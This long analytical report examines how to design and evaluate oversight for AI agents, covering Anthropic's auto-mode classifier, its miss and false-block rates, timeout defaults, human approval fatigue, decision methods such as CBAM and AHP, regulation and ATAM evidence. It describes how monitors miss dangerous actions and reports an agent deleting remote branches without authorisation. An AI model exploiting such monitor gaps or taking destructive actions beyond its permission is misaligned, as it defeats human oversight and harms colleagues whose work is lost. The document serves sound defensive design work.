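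The estimate of 80 approvals a day may be far too low, because the study counted every tool call, including many harmless ones that a check like auto mode's would never review. In Trębacz and colleagues' example from OpenAI, only 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer. If 80 of those 10,000 actions were irreversible and all 80 reached the reviewer, they would make up 11% of reviewed actions. At that rate, the company would face about 1,100 approvals a day, which would take more than nine hours to read.

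The benefit depends on what the reviewers catch. If they see only the actions that both stages have let through, they would have to catch more than about 60% of the dangerous ones to do better than the filter alone, which would need no reviewers. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 14% if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. An engineer with 80 well-explained requests may do much better, but the company would have to test that. Using the filter alone for the 80 irreversible actions would wrongly block about seven a day, which somebody could carry out by hand.

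The order of the checks also matters. Claude Code users can write "ask" rules that force a prompt for chosen commands, even in auto mode. Anthropic documents that these rules take effect before the classifier, so the person's approval seems to replace the classifier's check for those commands. If that person approves as readily as the testers did, the rule makes the most dangerous actions less safe. The operations agent should run the automatic check first and then ask the person.

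There is still a good reason to treat irreversible actions separately, with or without a reviewer. The break-even rule counts every miss as equally bad. Suppose nine of the ten dangerous actions each day are repairable, and missing one is as bad as 100 false blocks, while the tenth is irreversible and missing it is as bad as 20,000. The average is 2,090, well above the break-even point of 778, so under the rule the company uses the filter alone for every action and accepts 849 false blocks a day. If it applies the rule to each group separately, it uses both stages for the repairable actions and the filter alone for the irreversible ones. False blocks then fall to about 46 a day, with no more irreversible misses than before. Repairable misses rise from about 0.6 to 1.5 a day, but even counting each as 100 false blocks, the increase is much smaller than the drop in false blocks.

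### Sorting the findings

The table uses the targets from the coding agent's scenarios, since the operations agent also deletes branches and runs routine commands.

| Design decision | Type | What depends on it | Risk or non-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the second stage | Tradeoff point | Fewer false blocks, more misses | Risk: 17% misses against a target of 1% |
| Strictness of the filter | Tradeoff point | A looser filter means less waiting but probably more misses | Risk: it flags 8.5% of harmless commands, and the limit for single commands allows 5% |
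| Going ahead after a timeout | Tradeoff point | Work continues, but so do dangerous actions | Risk, and a severe one if the time limit is below 4.3 seconds |
| Which actions skip the check | Tradeoff point | Less waiting, more misses | Risk: nobody has counted the dangerous actions among them |
| Human approval of irreversible actions | Tradeoff point | Possibly fewer misses, more waiting and attention | Risk until somebody tests what the reviewers catch |
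| Spare computing capacity for the check | Sensitivity point for safety, if timeouts go ahead | More capacity means fewer timeouts | Risk until somebody measures timeouts under heavy load |
| Speed of the reasoning check | Sensitivity point for latency | The wait for flagged actions | Non-risk for whole tasks: about 26 seconds against a limit of 45 |

Spare capacity counts as a sensitivity point because adding more doesn't worsen anything the scenarios measure. But it costs money, so a company that treated cost as a quality attribute would call it a tradeoff point.

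The last row holds only while the time limit is long. If the limit is one second and the action goes ahead by default when time runs out, the speed of the reasoning check determines whether it stops anything. A team that analysed latency and safety in separate meetings could easily record the speed as harmless in one and never mention it in the other.

The false block rate is not among the non-risks, although 0.4% is well under the 2% that the authorised-deletion scenario allows. The 0.4% is an average over ordinary work, and deletions are more likely to look suspicious. In Machine Heart's summary of the stress test, auto mode's false block rate rose from 9.2% on low-risk requests to 34.8% on high-risk ones. The company would have to test authorised deletions separately.

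At these rates, neither the one-stage nor the two-stage design comes near the 1% target for mistaken deletions. The company therefore has to restrict what the agent can delete, find a better check or change the target.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 17% miss rate was measured on only 52 test actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. For the operations agent, that is between 0.9 and 3 misses a day.

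The break-even rule depends on the gap between the two miss rates, which is estimated from even fewer cases. The second stage wrongly released about five or six of the 52 actions, and the gap is that share. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 22%, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about 370 to 1,600 false blocks per miss. If the company considers a miss as bad as 100 or 5,000 false blocks, it can decide despite this uncertainty, but at 800 the measurements are too imprecise to decide.

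The dangerous share is a bigger problem, because the company has assumed it. For a rough comparison, Auto-review in OpenAI's example refused seven of 720 requests, and it catches about 90% of dangerous ones in tests. If all seven refusals were right, there were about eight dangerous requests, or 1 in 90. Counted against all 10,000 actions, including those that stayed in the sandbox, the share is about 1 in 1,300. The break-even point is about 70 false blocks on the first figure and 1,000 on the second, so the company has to specify which actions it is counting.

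The company could estimate its own share by reading the 860 or so actions that the filter flags in a day. At a minute each, this would take about 14 hours and should turn up roughly nine of the ten dangerous actions. The review wouldn't show what the filter missed, and one day's count could easily be five or fifteen instead of nine, so the company would want to repeat it.

The rates may also be wrong for this kind of work. The stress test used branch clean-up, job cancellation, service restarts and the removal of old build files, which are much closer to the operations agent's tasks than ordinary coding is. With the error rates that Ji and colleagues measured for reviewed actions, the two-stage check would miss about seven dangerous actions a day and block about 3,200 harmless ones. These figures are probably too pessimistic because the test requests were deliberately ambiguous, but they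 show how much the error rates depend on how clearly people instruct the agent.

Later versions of the classifier may do better. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The company in this example can't put the new figure into the rule, because Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't a rate for real traffic and doesn't report how the change affected false blocks.

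An average of 1.7 misses a day can mislead even if it is correct, because the misses may come in clusters. If misses were independent, the agent would have none on about 18% of days and more than five on fewer than one day in 100. But most of the misses that Anthropic examined had the same cause, a classifier that took a vague instruction as permission. One such instruction to an operations agent could lead to 50 wrong deletions in an afternoon, all approved for the same reason. If misses always came in groups of 50, the same average would mean one bad afternoon about once a month and no misses in between. A two-week trial with no misses would then be weak evidence of a low miss rate. The 50 deletions could also do much more harm together than they would separately, for example if the agent deleted both the files and their backups.

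The miss rate may also vary with severity. In the stress test, auto mode missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object and 78% when it covered the widest range of objects. If that pattern holds for the operations agent, the actions that get through will tend to be the smaller ones, and the average miss will do less harm than the average dangerous action. The company could check this by grading its own test cases on the scale Anthropic used for real sessions, which runs from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) through 7 (deleting rows from a production database) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code). It could then measure separate miss rates for the low and high grades and apply the break-even rule to each.

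## Choosing a design and recording the decision

An ATAM review shows a team which of its decisions are tradeoff points, but the team still has to choose a design. For the operations agent, the break-even rule settled the choice between two versions of a single check. Most teams have to compare several designs on several qualities with a limited budget, and which design ranks first can depend on the method they use, even with the same measurements.

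### Benefit per unit of cost

The Cost Benefit Analysis Method (CBAM) builds on ATAM's results by adding an economic analysis. In *Making Architecture Design Decisions*, Kazman, Asundi and Klein (2002) tried it on the NASA satellite data system, where an ATAM review had produced more proposed changes than the project manager could afford.

In step 1, the stakeholders collect the scenarios from ATAM, add new ones and keep the most important third. In step 2, they give each scenario four response levels: worst, current, desired and best. At NASA, for example, 5% of orders for data failed on submission, and the team wanted to cut this to 1%. In step 3, each stakeholder spreads 100 votes over the scenarios, and the group keeps the top half, using the votes as weights. The NASA team agreed on its weights by discussion instead and gave failed orders 15 of the 100 votes. In step 4, the stakeholders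 give each response level a utility from 0 to 100. At NASA, the 5% failure rate scored 70 and the 1% rate scored 100.

In step 5, the architects propose strategies and predict the response each would achieve in every scenario it affects. One NASA strategy was to save each order as soon as it arrived, which the architects expected to cut failures to 2%. In step 6, the team estimates the utility of each predicted response from the response levels it has already scored. It gave the 2% failure rate a utility of 90. In step 7, the team subtracts the current utility in each scenario, multiplies the difference by the scenario's weight and adds up the results. Saving orders gained 20 points on failed orders, 30 on lost orders and 20 on orders that staff had to track by hand, so its total benefit was 15 × 20 + 15 × 30 + 10 × 20 = 950.

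In step 8, the team ranks the strategies by benefit divided by cost and funds them from the top until the money runs out. In step 9, it checks the results against intuition. If the choices don't fit the business goals, the team looks for what it overlooked and may repeat the steps.

In a second round, the NASA team replaced single estimates with ranges. The table shows four of the ten strategies, with the midpoint of each range of returns.

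| Strategy | Benefit | Cost | Return | Return with uncertainty | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save each order on arrival | 950 | 1,200 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1st, then 4th |
| Combine small orders | 275 | 400 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 2nd, then 1st |
| Split large orders | 200 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.51 | Joint 3rd, then joint 2nd |
| Track every item in an order | 225 | 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 10th, then 8th |

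Saving orders lost first place because its cost could rise from 1,200 to about 7,150 if all four cost risks the team had identified occurred in full, including 10% for estimating error. If the risks were independent, all four would occur only about 5% of the time. But weighting each risk by the probability the stakeholders gave it also leaves the average return below 0.4, so the strategy loses first place under either calculation.

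The new winner's position looks less secure. Combining small orders would send users fewer notifications, but it would also reduce the share of very large requests that finish on time from 60% to 55%. The team counted this as a loss of 5 utility points, the figure given by extending the line between the current and desired levels downwards. However, the stakeholders had said that utility was zero below 50%. If utility falls in a straight line from 70 at 60% to 0 at 50%, the loss is 35 points, the total benefit drops from 275 to 125, and the strategy falls from second to sixth in the first ranking. A team that used CBAM for an agent could easily make the same mistake with safety, by assuming that a rise in misses lowers utility about as much as an equal fall raises it.

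Kazman and colleagues compare CBAM to a financial adviser, who informs a client's choice but doesn't make it. They suggest that managers should seek better estimates when the probability that one strategy beats another is between 0.4 and 0.6. The strategy of saving orders had a 49% chance of beating that of splitting large orders, so the ranking was no real reason to prefer either.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

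People often find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on each. The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, turns such comparisons into weights. A team compares the qualities two at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (vastly more important).

Suppose the operations agent's team says that safety is twice as important as usefulness and three times as important as latency, and that usefulness is twice as important as latency. To get the weights, the team multiplies each quality's ratios, including 1 for the comparison with itself, and takes the cube root because there are three qualities:

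- Safety: ∛(1 × 2 × 3) = 1.82
- Usefulness: ∛(1/2 × 1 × 2) = 1.00
- Latency: ∛(1/3 × 1/2 × 1) = 0.55

Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 54%, 30% and 16%.

These answers contradict each other slightly. If safety is twice as important as usefulness, and usefulness twice as important as latency, then safety should be four times as important as latency, not three. AHP measures such contradictions with a consistency ratio, and the usual advice is to reconsider the answers if the ratio exceeds 0.1. Here it is below 0.01, so the team would keep its answers.

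The team has three designs to compare. "Check only" is the two-stage check with full permissions. "Check plus undo" adds a copy of every file or branch before the agent changes or deletes it, and refuses any deletion it can't copy. Under "proposals only", the agent writes the commands and an engineer runs them. The scores below are invented percentages:

| Design | Safety: dangerous actions that do no lasting harm | Latency: actions that start within one second | Usefulness: tasks finished without help | Weighted total |
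|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | 80 | 90 | 90 | 84.6 |
| Check plus undo | 96 | 70 | 70 | 84.0 |
| Proposals only | 99 | 0 | 40 | 65.5 |

The check-only design ranks first. It lets through five times as much lasting harm as check plus undo, but it is faster and finishes more work, and these advantages outweigh the added harm.

For a sensitivity analysis, the team changes one weight, keeps the others in proportion and looks for the point at which the winner changes. Here the winner changes when safety's weight rises from 54% to 56%. It also changes if the team revises a single answer to make safety four times as important as latency, as its other two answers imply. Check plus undo then wins by 84.9 to 84.3. The team's original answers therefore passed the consistency test despite a contradiction large enough to decide the result.

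The scales matter as much as the weights. Cutting lasting harm from 20% of dangerous actions to 4% counts as 16 points, less than the 20 points that separate the same designs on latency. Nobody on the team chose this result, which comes from using raw percentages in the sum. In the original form of AHP, the team would also compare the designs in pairs under each quality, and might well judge check plus undo five times as safe. But a known flaw of this version is that adding another design can reverse the order of the existing ones.

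### A floor under safety

In a weighted sum, enough speed can make up for almost any amount of harm. A safety floor prevents this by setting a minimum safety level that every design must meet, however fast or useful it is. Suppose the company decides that at most 10% of dangerous actions may do lasting harm. With the check-only design, 20% do, so the team rejects it before calculating any weighted sums and chooses the design that combines the check with undo.

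The result also depends much less on the weights. Among the remaining designs, "check plus undo" stays ahead until safety has about 94% of the weight. The result now depends on the floor instead. A floor of 3% would leave "proposals only" as the sole option, and a floor of 20% would bring back "check only".

A floor makes most sense when a faster agent benefits some people and harms others, such as the colleague who loses a branch. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's AI Risk Management Framework, also supports this kind of limit in extreme cases. It advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm already under way, until they can manage those risks, and it makes no exception for very useful systems.

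But NIST also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because no organisation can prevent every failure and unrealistic expectations waste resources. A strict floor can reduce safety if it leads people to switch the checks off. Suppose the company sets the floor at 2%, which forces it to use proposals only, and some employees respond by running an agent with no check at all. Under proposals only, 1% of dangerous actions do lasting harm, but with no check nearly all of them might. Once unchecked agents account for about 3% of dangerous actions, the company suffers more lasting harm than if everybody had used check plus undo.

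That share is plausible, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. But the figure doesn't show how many of those users would have kept a lighter check, so it is only weak evidence that strict floors drive people away.

Someone also has to justify the floor. NIST doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance and expects organisations to define a reasonable one where no law or sector guideline does. The 10% in this example has little justification beyond separating two of the designs. The team should agree on the floor before it measures anything, because a team that has seen the scores can set the floor to suit the design it already prefers. A human baseline would help the team choose. For example, if engineers doing the same work by hand permanently lost two branches a year, the team can ask why the agent should be allowed to lose more.

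A floor seems right for irreversible harm to people who had no part in the decision, as long as at least one design that people will use can meet it. CBAM or a weighted sum is more suitable for everything else, such as deciding how much delay an extra finished task is worth.

### What outside rules require

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), another part of the same voluntary framework, accepts that analysis can show how large a tradeoff is without showing how to resolve it. The answer depends on the values at stake, and organisations should reach it in a transparent and justifiable way. NIST also wants people to use judgement when setting thresholds. Either a weighted sum or a floor could satisfy this guidance, provided it isn't just a default that nobody chose.

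NIST is revising the framework, and in February 2026 it also started an initiative on agents. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. An agent that tidies up code branches would usually fall outside them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the oversight rule, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely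 too much on a system's output.

These requirements make it risky to rely on approval prompts alone. If a provider's reviewers approved as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's paid testers did, the provider would struggle to call its oversight effective. An automatic check could support the reviewers, but a person would still need the power to intervene.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It sets no maximum miss rate or delay, so the provider has to choose a level of oversight and justify it. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This works like a legal minimum, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

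None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I

The Annex III duties would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If an agent gets a new model every few months, whether the rules apply may depend on which changes count as significant, and a dated list of changes would help to settle the question.

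Providers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for monitoring them after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Commission has to publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

Two international standards cover architecture evaluation. ISO/IEC/IEEE 42020 sets out processes for managing architectures, and 42030 deals specifically with evaluating them. Both are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them. *A Process to Compare ATAM and Chapter 9 of ISO/IEC/IEEE 42020:2019*, by Melo and Soares, describes the ten evaluation tasks in 42020, which run from planning the work to communicating the results. The standard doesn't prescribe a method, so a team can use ATAM to carry out the tasks. A team that follows the standard can't stop at a list of risks, because it also has to formulate conclusions and recommendations, which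 ATAM leaves optional. Melo and Soares find that ATAM gives risks more attention than the standard does.

### A decision record

Software teams often keep a short record of each important architecture decision. For an agent's oversight, the record has to explain the choice to somebody who wasn't at the meeting and make clear when it no longer holds. The operations agent's record might look like this, again with invented results:

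| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use check plus undo for all unattended work |
| Date and versions | 4 December 2026. Agent 3.2, check 1.4, configuration 18 |
| Safety floor | At most 10% of dangerous actions do lasting harm, and at most 1% of mistaken deletions |
| Options rejected | Check only: 60 of 300 dangerous test actions did lasting harm (20%), which is above the floor. Proposals only: 3 of 300 (1%), but the agent finished only 40% of tasks without help |
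| Measured rates | 12 of 300 dangerous test actions did lasting harm (4%, plausible range 2% to 7%). None of 300 mistaken deletions did. 70% of actions started within a second, and the agent finished 70% of tasks without help |
| Assumption | The agent attempts about 10 dangerous actions a day. Nobody has measured this |
| Accepted risk | About three wrong emails or cancelled jobs a week that nobody can undo |
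| Owner of the risk | Head of operations |
| Who may change the setting | Any engineer may make it stricter. Only the head of operations may loosen it, with the security lead's agreement, and the old setting returns after 24 hours unless they reopen the decision |
| What reopens the decision | A new model; a new tool or permission; a changed default; an incident that the accepted risk doesn't cover; 20 or more misses in the monthly test of 300 dangerous actions |
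| Next review | 4 March 2027, even if nothing has changed |

The accepted risk is stated as a number of events because a percentage is hard to picture. A head of operations who would approve a 4% miss rate might object to three wrong emails or cancelled jobs a week, and should have the chance to do so before release. NIST similarly argues that documenting residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has taken its planned measures, makes the provider consider it fully and tells users what might go wrong. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft, open for comment until 7 December, that also encourages organisations to describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks.

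The rejected options are worth keeping in the record because the reasons for rejecting them may stop applying. If a better model lowered the check-only design's miss rate to 5%, the design would meet the general floor and might finish more work. The team would then only have to test whether it also met the 1% limit for deletions, which that design can't reverse because it keeps no copies.

The limit of 20 misses allows for chance. At a true rate of 4%, a test of 300 actions produces 12 misses on average and reaches 20 only about 2% of the time. If the true rate rose to the floor of 10%, the average would be 30, and the test would reach 20 about 98% of the time. A limit of 13 would trigger a review in almost half the months even if the true rate stayed at 4%, and people would soon learn to ignore it. The test also needs new cases from time to time, or the team may tune the check to the same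 300 actions.

The team should revisit the decision before switching to a new model, even if the model's maker describes it as safer. This needn't take another three days of meetings, because the team can rerun the tests first and call the stakeholders together only if the results change the comparison or break a limit.

Changed defaults are harder to notice, and a team that simply installs updates, such as Vibe's, can end up with settings it never chose. A program can compare the live configuration with the record after every update and alert the team if they differ. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide to NIST's suggested actions by the privacy group EPIC, includes keeping a database that records every system change, the reason for it, and how the team made, tested and deployed it.

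The team should also count incidents that did no lasting damage. Each time somebody restores a wrongly deleted branch from its copy, the check has missed a dangerous action. Logging every restoration gives the team a running count of such misses in real use, which a test on prepared cases can't provide. The count will be too low, because some people won't notice a missing branch until its copy has expired.

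## How well architecture evaluation works in industry

An ATAM evaluation at NASA took 282 person-hours, and a team about to deploy an agent would want to know what that much work achieves. Most of the evidence comes from people who took part in evaluations, and many of the researchers who collected it developed the methods or carry out evaluations for clients. The evidence gives fairly good grounds to think that evaluations help people understand a design and find risks in it. There is much less evidence that the finished systems fail less often.

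### What participants report

*The Impact of Conducting ATAM Evaluations on Army Programs* (Nord, Bergey and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 12 US Army projects, which held a total of 11 ATAM evaluations and five Quality Attribute Workshops between 2002 and 2007. In a Quality Attribute Workshop, stakeholders work out which qualities matter most before an architecture exists.

| Reported result | Projects |
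|---|---|
| Better understanding of quality requirements, design decisions and risks | 12 of 12 |
| Better basis for understanding and controlling cost and schedule | 10 of 12 |
| Improved architecture | 8 of 12 |
| Higher-quality system | 6 of 10 |
| Lower cost than the techniques the project usually used | 6 of 12 |
| Overall savings in cost and schedule | A minority |

Participants gave less favourable answers about the finished system than about the meetings. They can tell whether they understand a design better than before, but they can judge whether the system is better only by comparing it with one that nobody built. Their answers about cost are also hard to interpret, because the Army paid for some evaluations centrally and a project may have counted only its own staff's time.

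The Software Engineering Institute, which developed ATAM, also produced the survey, and Mark Klein co-wrote both the survey and the original report on the method. Nord and colleagues say that the conditions in which projects used the method strongly affected the results, and that projects benefit most if they plan for evaluation from the start. That is plausible, but 12 projects are too few to distinguish a good method used badly from one that helps less than its developers believe.

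The projects' later actions are somewhat better evidence than their opinions, although both are self-reported. All 12 used some of the results, for example by formally tracking the risks. Eleven used the same techniques to look for further risks, and seven adopted the methods or specified their use. Only three invested in formal training.

AT&T had a much larger review programme. Abowd, Bass and colleagues (1997) report in *Recommended Best Industrial Practice for Software Architecture Evaluation* that it had carried out about 300 full reviews, all on projects of at least 700 staff-days. Project managers estimated that a review took 70 staff-days on average and reduced project costs by 10%. On these figures, a 700-staff-day project would save only the 70 staff-days its review takes, while a 3,000-staff-day project would save 300 for the same review effort.

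Both figures are managers' estimates, and no manager could see how the same project would have gone without a review. The break-even point depends heavily on the estimated saving. If reviews actually saved 2%, a project would need to take 3,500 staff-days for a review to save as much time as it used. Abowd and colleagues collected the figures at workshops for companies they knew to be experienced in architecture evaluation or committed to it, so companies that had tried it and given up were unlikely to attend.

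Joseph Maranzano, who attended for AT&T, later wrote with Rozsypal and colleagues in *Architecture reviews* (2005) that such reviews find problems before they become costly and give senior managers timely information for their decisions. The second purpose may matter more for an agent, because someone senior has to accept the harm that its checks will miss.

### Evidence from systems in use

A few anecdotes link architecture reviews to how systems later performed. Dedolph, a consultant who teaches a review method based on the one at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, cites the telephone switches in the basement of the World Trade Center. After the towers collapsed, the switches detected which lines still worked and kept connecting calls on backup power for several days. Dedolph attributes this reliability partly to early architecture reviews. The reviews may well have helped, but a single success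 can't show how the switches would have performed without them.

Abowd and colleagues recount a review that found a funds-transfer system could handle only half the volume its owner wanted. They also describe an accounting system that had no review. Its developers expected to rewrite it in two years, but after seven years and three attempts it still missed its performance goals. People retell such cases because they are striking, so they are weak evidence about the average review.

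A fair test would compare similar projects with and without an evaluation and count the failures after release. None of the studies described here did this. Comparing evaluated and unevaluated systems without checking that they are similar could mislead in either direction. Bass, Nord and colleagues (2006), in *Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations*, point out that clients may call in evaluators because they already suspect severe risks. Such systems might fail more often than others even if the evaluation helped. An organisation that pays for an evaluation may also be more careful in other ways, which could make the evaluation look more effective than it was.

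The evidence for agents is weaker still, because the main published test, the Luna case, has no measurements from before and after the redesign. Such measurements should be easier to get for agents than for most systems. Learning how often a satellite data system fails can take years, but a team can run the same 300 dangerous test actions against an agent's old and new designs and compare the harm. To find out whether ATAM caused any improvement, a second team would have to redesign the same agent after an ordinary design review.

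### What evaluators find

Bass and colleagues analysed the final reports of 18 ATAM evaluations from 2000 to 2005, which contained 99 risk themes. In 57 of them, the project had failed to do or decide something, such as defining an overall architecture. Another 25 came from a questionable decision, such as choosing an operating system that couldn't keep programs out of each other's memory. The other 17 fitted neither group or were too vague to classify. Omissions made up 58% of all themes, or 70% of those that fitted one of the two groups.

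The classification seems reliable, since two people who sorted the themes independently largely agreed. Boeing applied the same rules to 28 themes from its own evaluations and classified 16 as omissions, a similar share.

Teams can easily leave an agent's oversight settings undecided in the same way. In the worked example, a one-second time limit combined with a permissive default made the two-stage check useless, and a company could end up with that combination without anyone choosing it. An evaluator who asked what happens after a timeout would expose the problem. However, the counts don't show how serious the omissions were, and a method based largely on asking questions may be better at finding missing answers than wrong ones.

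A project's stated goals predicted its risks poorly. Eight of the ten projects with a performance goal had a performance risk, but so did five of the eight without a performance goal. Bass and colleagues conclude that goals and risks were unrelated, though with only 18 evaluations they could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship.

The choice of evaluators may also have affected the findings. Performance was among the most common kinds of risk, and the teams often included performance experts, who tended to look for problems in their own field. Similarly, an evaluation of an agent may find few security risks if none of the evaluators knows much about security.

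Bass and colleagues compared their categories with a published list of reasons why software projects fail. Most of the reasons, such as badly defined requirements and poor communication, matched a category, but stakeholder politics and commercial pressure did not. ATAM evaluators look mainly for risks in the architecture, so they can correctly identify a weak check but miss why nobody will be allowed the time to fix it.

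### What happens to the findings

Fraunhofer IESE, a German applied research institute, has evaluated more than 50 systems for industrial customers. *All Architecture Evaluation is not the Same* (Naab, 2013) reports that these ranged from 10,000 to 10 million lines of code, and some were 30 years old. The evaluators spent between 4 and 200 person-days on each evaluation, and the organisation whose product they examined spent another 2 to 60. The effort depended on factors such as the size of the system, the number of stakeholders and how confident the client needed to be in the answer.

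The institute often had to reconstruct the architecture from the code because the documentation was missing. Automatic tools helped less than clients might expect, and Naab warns that they often produce attractive but useless diagrams. *Mitigating the risk of software change in practice* (Knodel and Naab, 2014) describes common misconceptions about what reconstruction can do. In the Mistral Vibe evaluation, for example, reconstruction couldn't recover the owner's priorities.

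After receiving the findings, some clients stopped the project, some started a new one to improve or replace the architecture, and some did nothing. Naab lists a lack of commitment to repairs among the problems that often can't be fixed.

Naab also found that the results were often not fully objective, and that some stakeholders tried to influence the interpretation to suit their own goals. The operations agent's 17% miss rate is based on so few test actions that a manager who wants fewer interruptions could argue that the true rate is lower, while a security lead could argue that it is higher. Stakeholders are likely to be more tempted to do this when a launch date depends on the result. Outside evaluators may find it easier to resist such pressure, although they also want to please their client.

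The Army had trouble acting on findings too. Blanchette and Bergey (2010), in *Advancing Architecture-Centric Practices in US Army Acquisition*, say that its evaluations had usually been reactive and opportunistic, which led to poor cooperation and a lack of follow-through. Bad timing also kept projects from getting the full benefit. Both worked at the Software Engineering Institute, so they had little reason to exaggerate these problems. The Army's survey responses and this criticism can both be accurate, because a project may track every risk in a database and still not change the design.

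### Which qualities people raise

Between 1999 and 2013, the Software Engineering Institute's evaluators collected scenarios from 31 ATAM projects. Modifiability, or how easily developers can change a system, was the most common concern throughout, accounting for 24% of the scenarios up to 2006 and 26% after that. Performance came second in the earlier period and a close third in the later one. The other main concerns were availability, interoperability with other systems and, more recently, ease of deployment, but not safety.

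Bass and colleagues' 15 categories of risk don't include safety either, although 12 of their 18 systems were for the US Department of Defense and three were in avionics. Boeing's eight ATAM evaluations did produce a safety category, so the method can identify safety risks. Neither source explains the difference. Some organisations may handle safety in a separate process, or the evaluators may have classified dangerous failures under availability or performance. About 80% of the performance scenarios in the later projects were about keeping a system working at an acceptable speed after a failure or a sharp rise in load.

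Classifying safety under availability would work badly for an agent. When the coding agent deleted the remote branches, the model was responding, the server was up and the command ran quickly. Scenarios about server and network failures wouldn't cover this case, so the team should include safety in the utility tree from the start.

The data from the 31 projects also come only from utility trees, not from the wider group's brainstorming, so the percentages mainly reflect the priorities of the people in charge. Operators and users might have mentioned safety more often.

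People's concerns change with their work. Ease of deployment didn't appear as a separate concern in the earlier projects, but it made up 10% of the scenarios for IT systems in the later ones. Miss rates and approval fatigue may become just as routine once more teams have run agents for a few years. Until then, a ready-made list such as AgentArcEval's catalogue can remind people to consider them.

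### How many teams use a method

PNNL's *Survey Reveals the State of Software Architecture Review Practice in Organizations* (2009) describes Muhammad Ali Babar and Ian Gorton's survey of 235 software practitioners. Most respondents evaluated architectures informally, relying on experience, and rarely used reviewers from outside the project. Abowd and colleagues had recommended outside reviewers more than a decade earlier. Babar and Gorton's article, *Software Architecture Review* (2009), concludes that practitioners were not yet fully aware of the available methods.

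More recent evidence suggests that effort also puts people off. Melo (2026), in *ISAA*, surveyed 11 software professionals in Brazil, and none used a specific evaluation framework. Seven knew of the ISO/IEC/IEEE 42020 standard, but only one had applied it. Seven said they would consider using Melo's own framework, and two said they wouldn't, mainly because they preferred simpler and more familiar solutions. Some doubted that the benefits would justify the work unless an organisation's systems kept failing. Eleven volunteers can't represent the industry, but their objection is reasonable.

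In *How do Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Architecture Research?*, Cavalcante, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experienced practitioners to assess 96 research papers. Most considered such research necessary. The practitioners complained that some papers had little practical use, fitted only a specific context or added little to what industry already did. The papers covered software architecture in general, so this is only indirect evidence about evaluation methods.

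Even strong institutional support doesn't make evaluation routine. By 2010 the Army had trained more than 500 staff in architecture, but only 14 of its projects had used ATAM or a Quality Attribute Workshop since 2002. Blanchette and Bergey still listed standard use of evaluations as a future opportunity. Low adoption is weak evidence of whether the methods work, because a team that skips an evaluation rarely learns what the results would have been. But low adoption limits how much the methods can improve the safety of agents.

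### Reviews that take half a day

Lightweight methods such as LASR (Lightweight Approach for Software Reviews) try to reduce the effort. Two to four developers can carry out a LASR review of their own system in half a day. They choose the three to five most important quality goals and set a target for each. They then look for risks to those goals, using a catalogue drawn from more than 100 earlier reviews, and estimate how far the system falls short. The result is a single diagram that managers can understand.

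*Team-Driven Architecture Evaluation with LASR* (Toth and Zörner, 2026) reports data from 75 reviews. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the paper's averages, using the midpoint of each group-size range and seven people for the largest groups.

| Reviewers | Average time | Average risks found | Risks per hour | Risks per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4.8 hours | 5.9 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
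| 3–4 | 4.2 hours | 7.1 | 1.71 | 0.49 |
| 5–6 | 5.2 hours | 7.9 | 1.52 | 0.28 |
| 7 or more | 7.2 hours | 9.6 | 1.33 | 0.19 or less |

Groups of one or two people find the most risks per person-hour, although groups of three or four look the most efficient if only the length of the meeting counts. A review by three or four people takes about 15 person-hours, roughly a twentieth of what NASA's ATAM evaluation took.

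A count of risks gives a trivial risk the same weight as a serious one, and Toth and Zörner raise the question of risk quality. If a seventh reviewer is the only one who has ever restored a deleted branch, the one risk they add may matter more than the other nine. Teams also chose their own group sizes, and larger groups may have reviewed larger systems, which have more risks to find.

Users of LASR seem to act on what they find. In Toth and Zörner's data, 74% of respondents took next steps immediately, another 12% intended to, and 4% made no further use of the findings. These results look better than the Army's, perhaps because the people who find the risks can often fix them without anyone else's approval. But Toth and Zörner developed LASR, and people who chose to use it and answer questions about it are likely to be among its more enthusiastic users.

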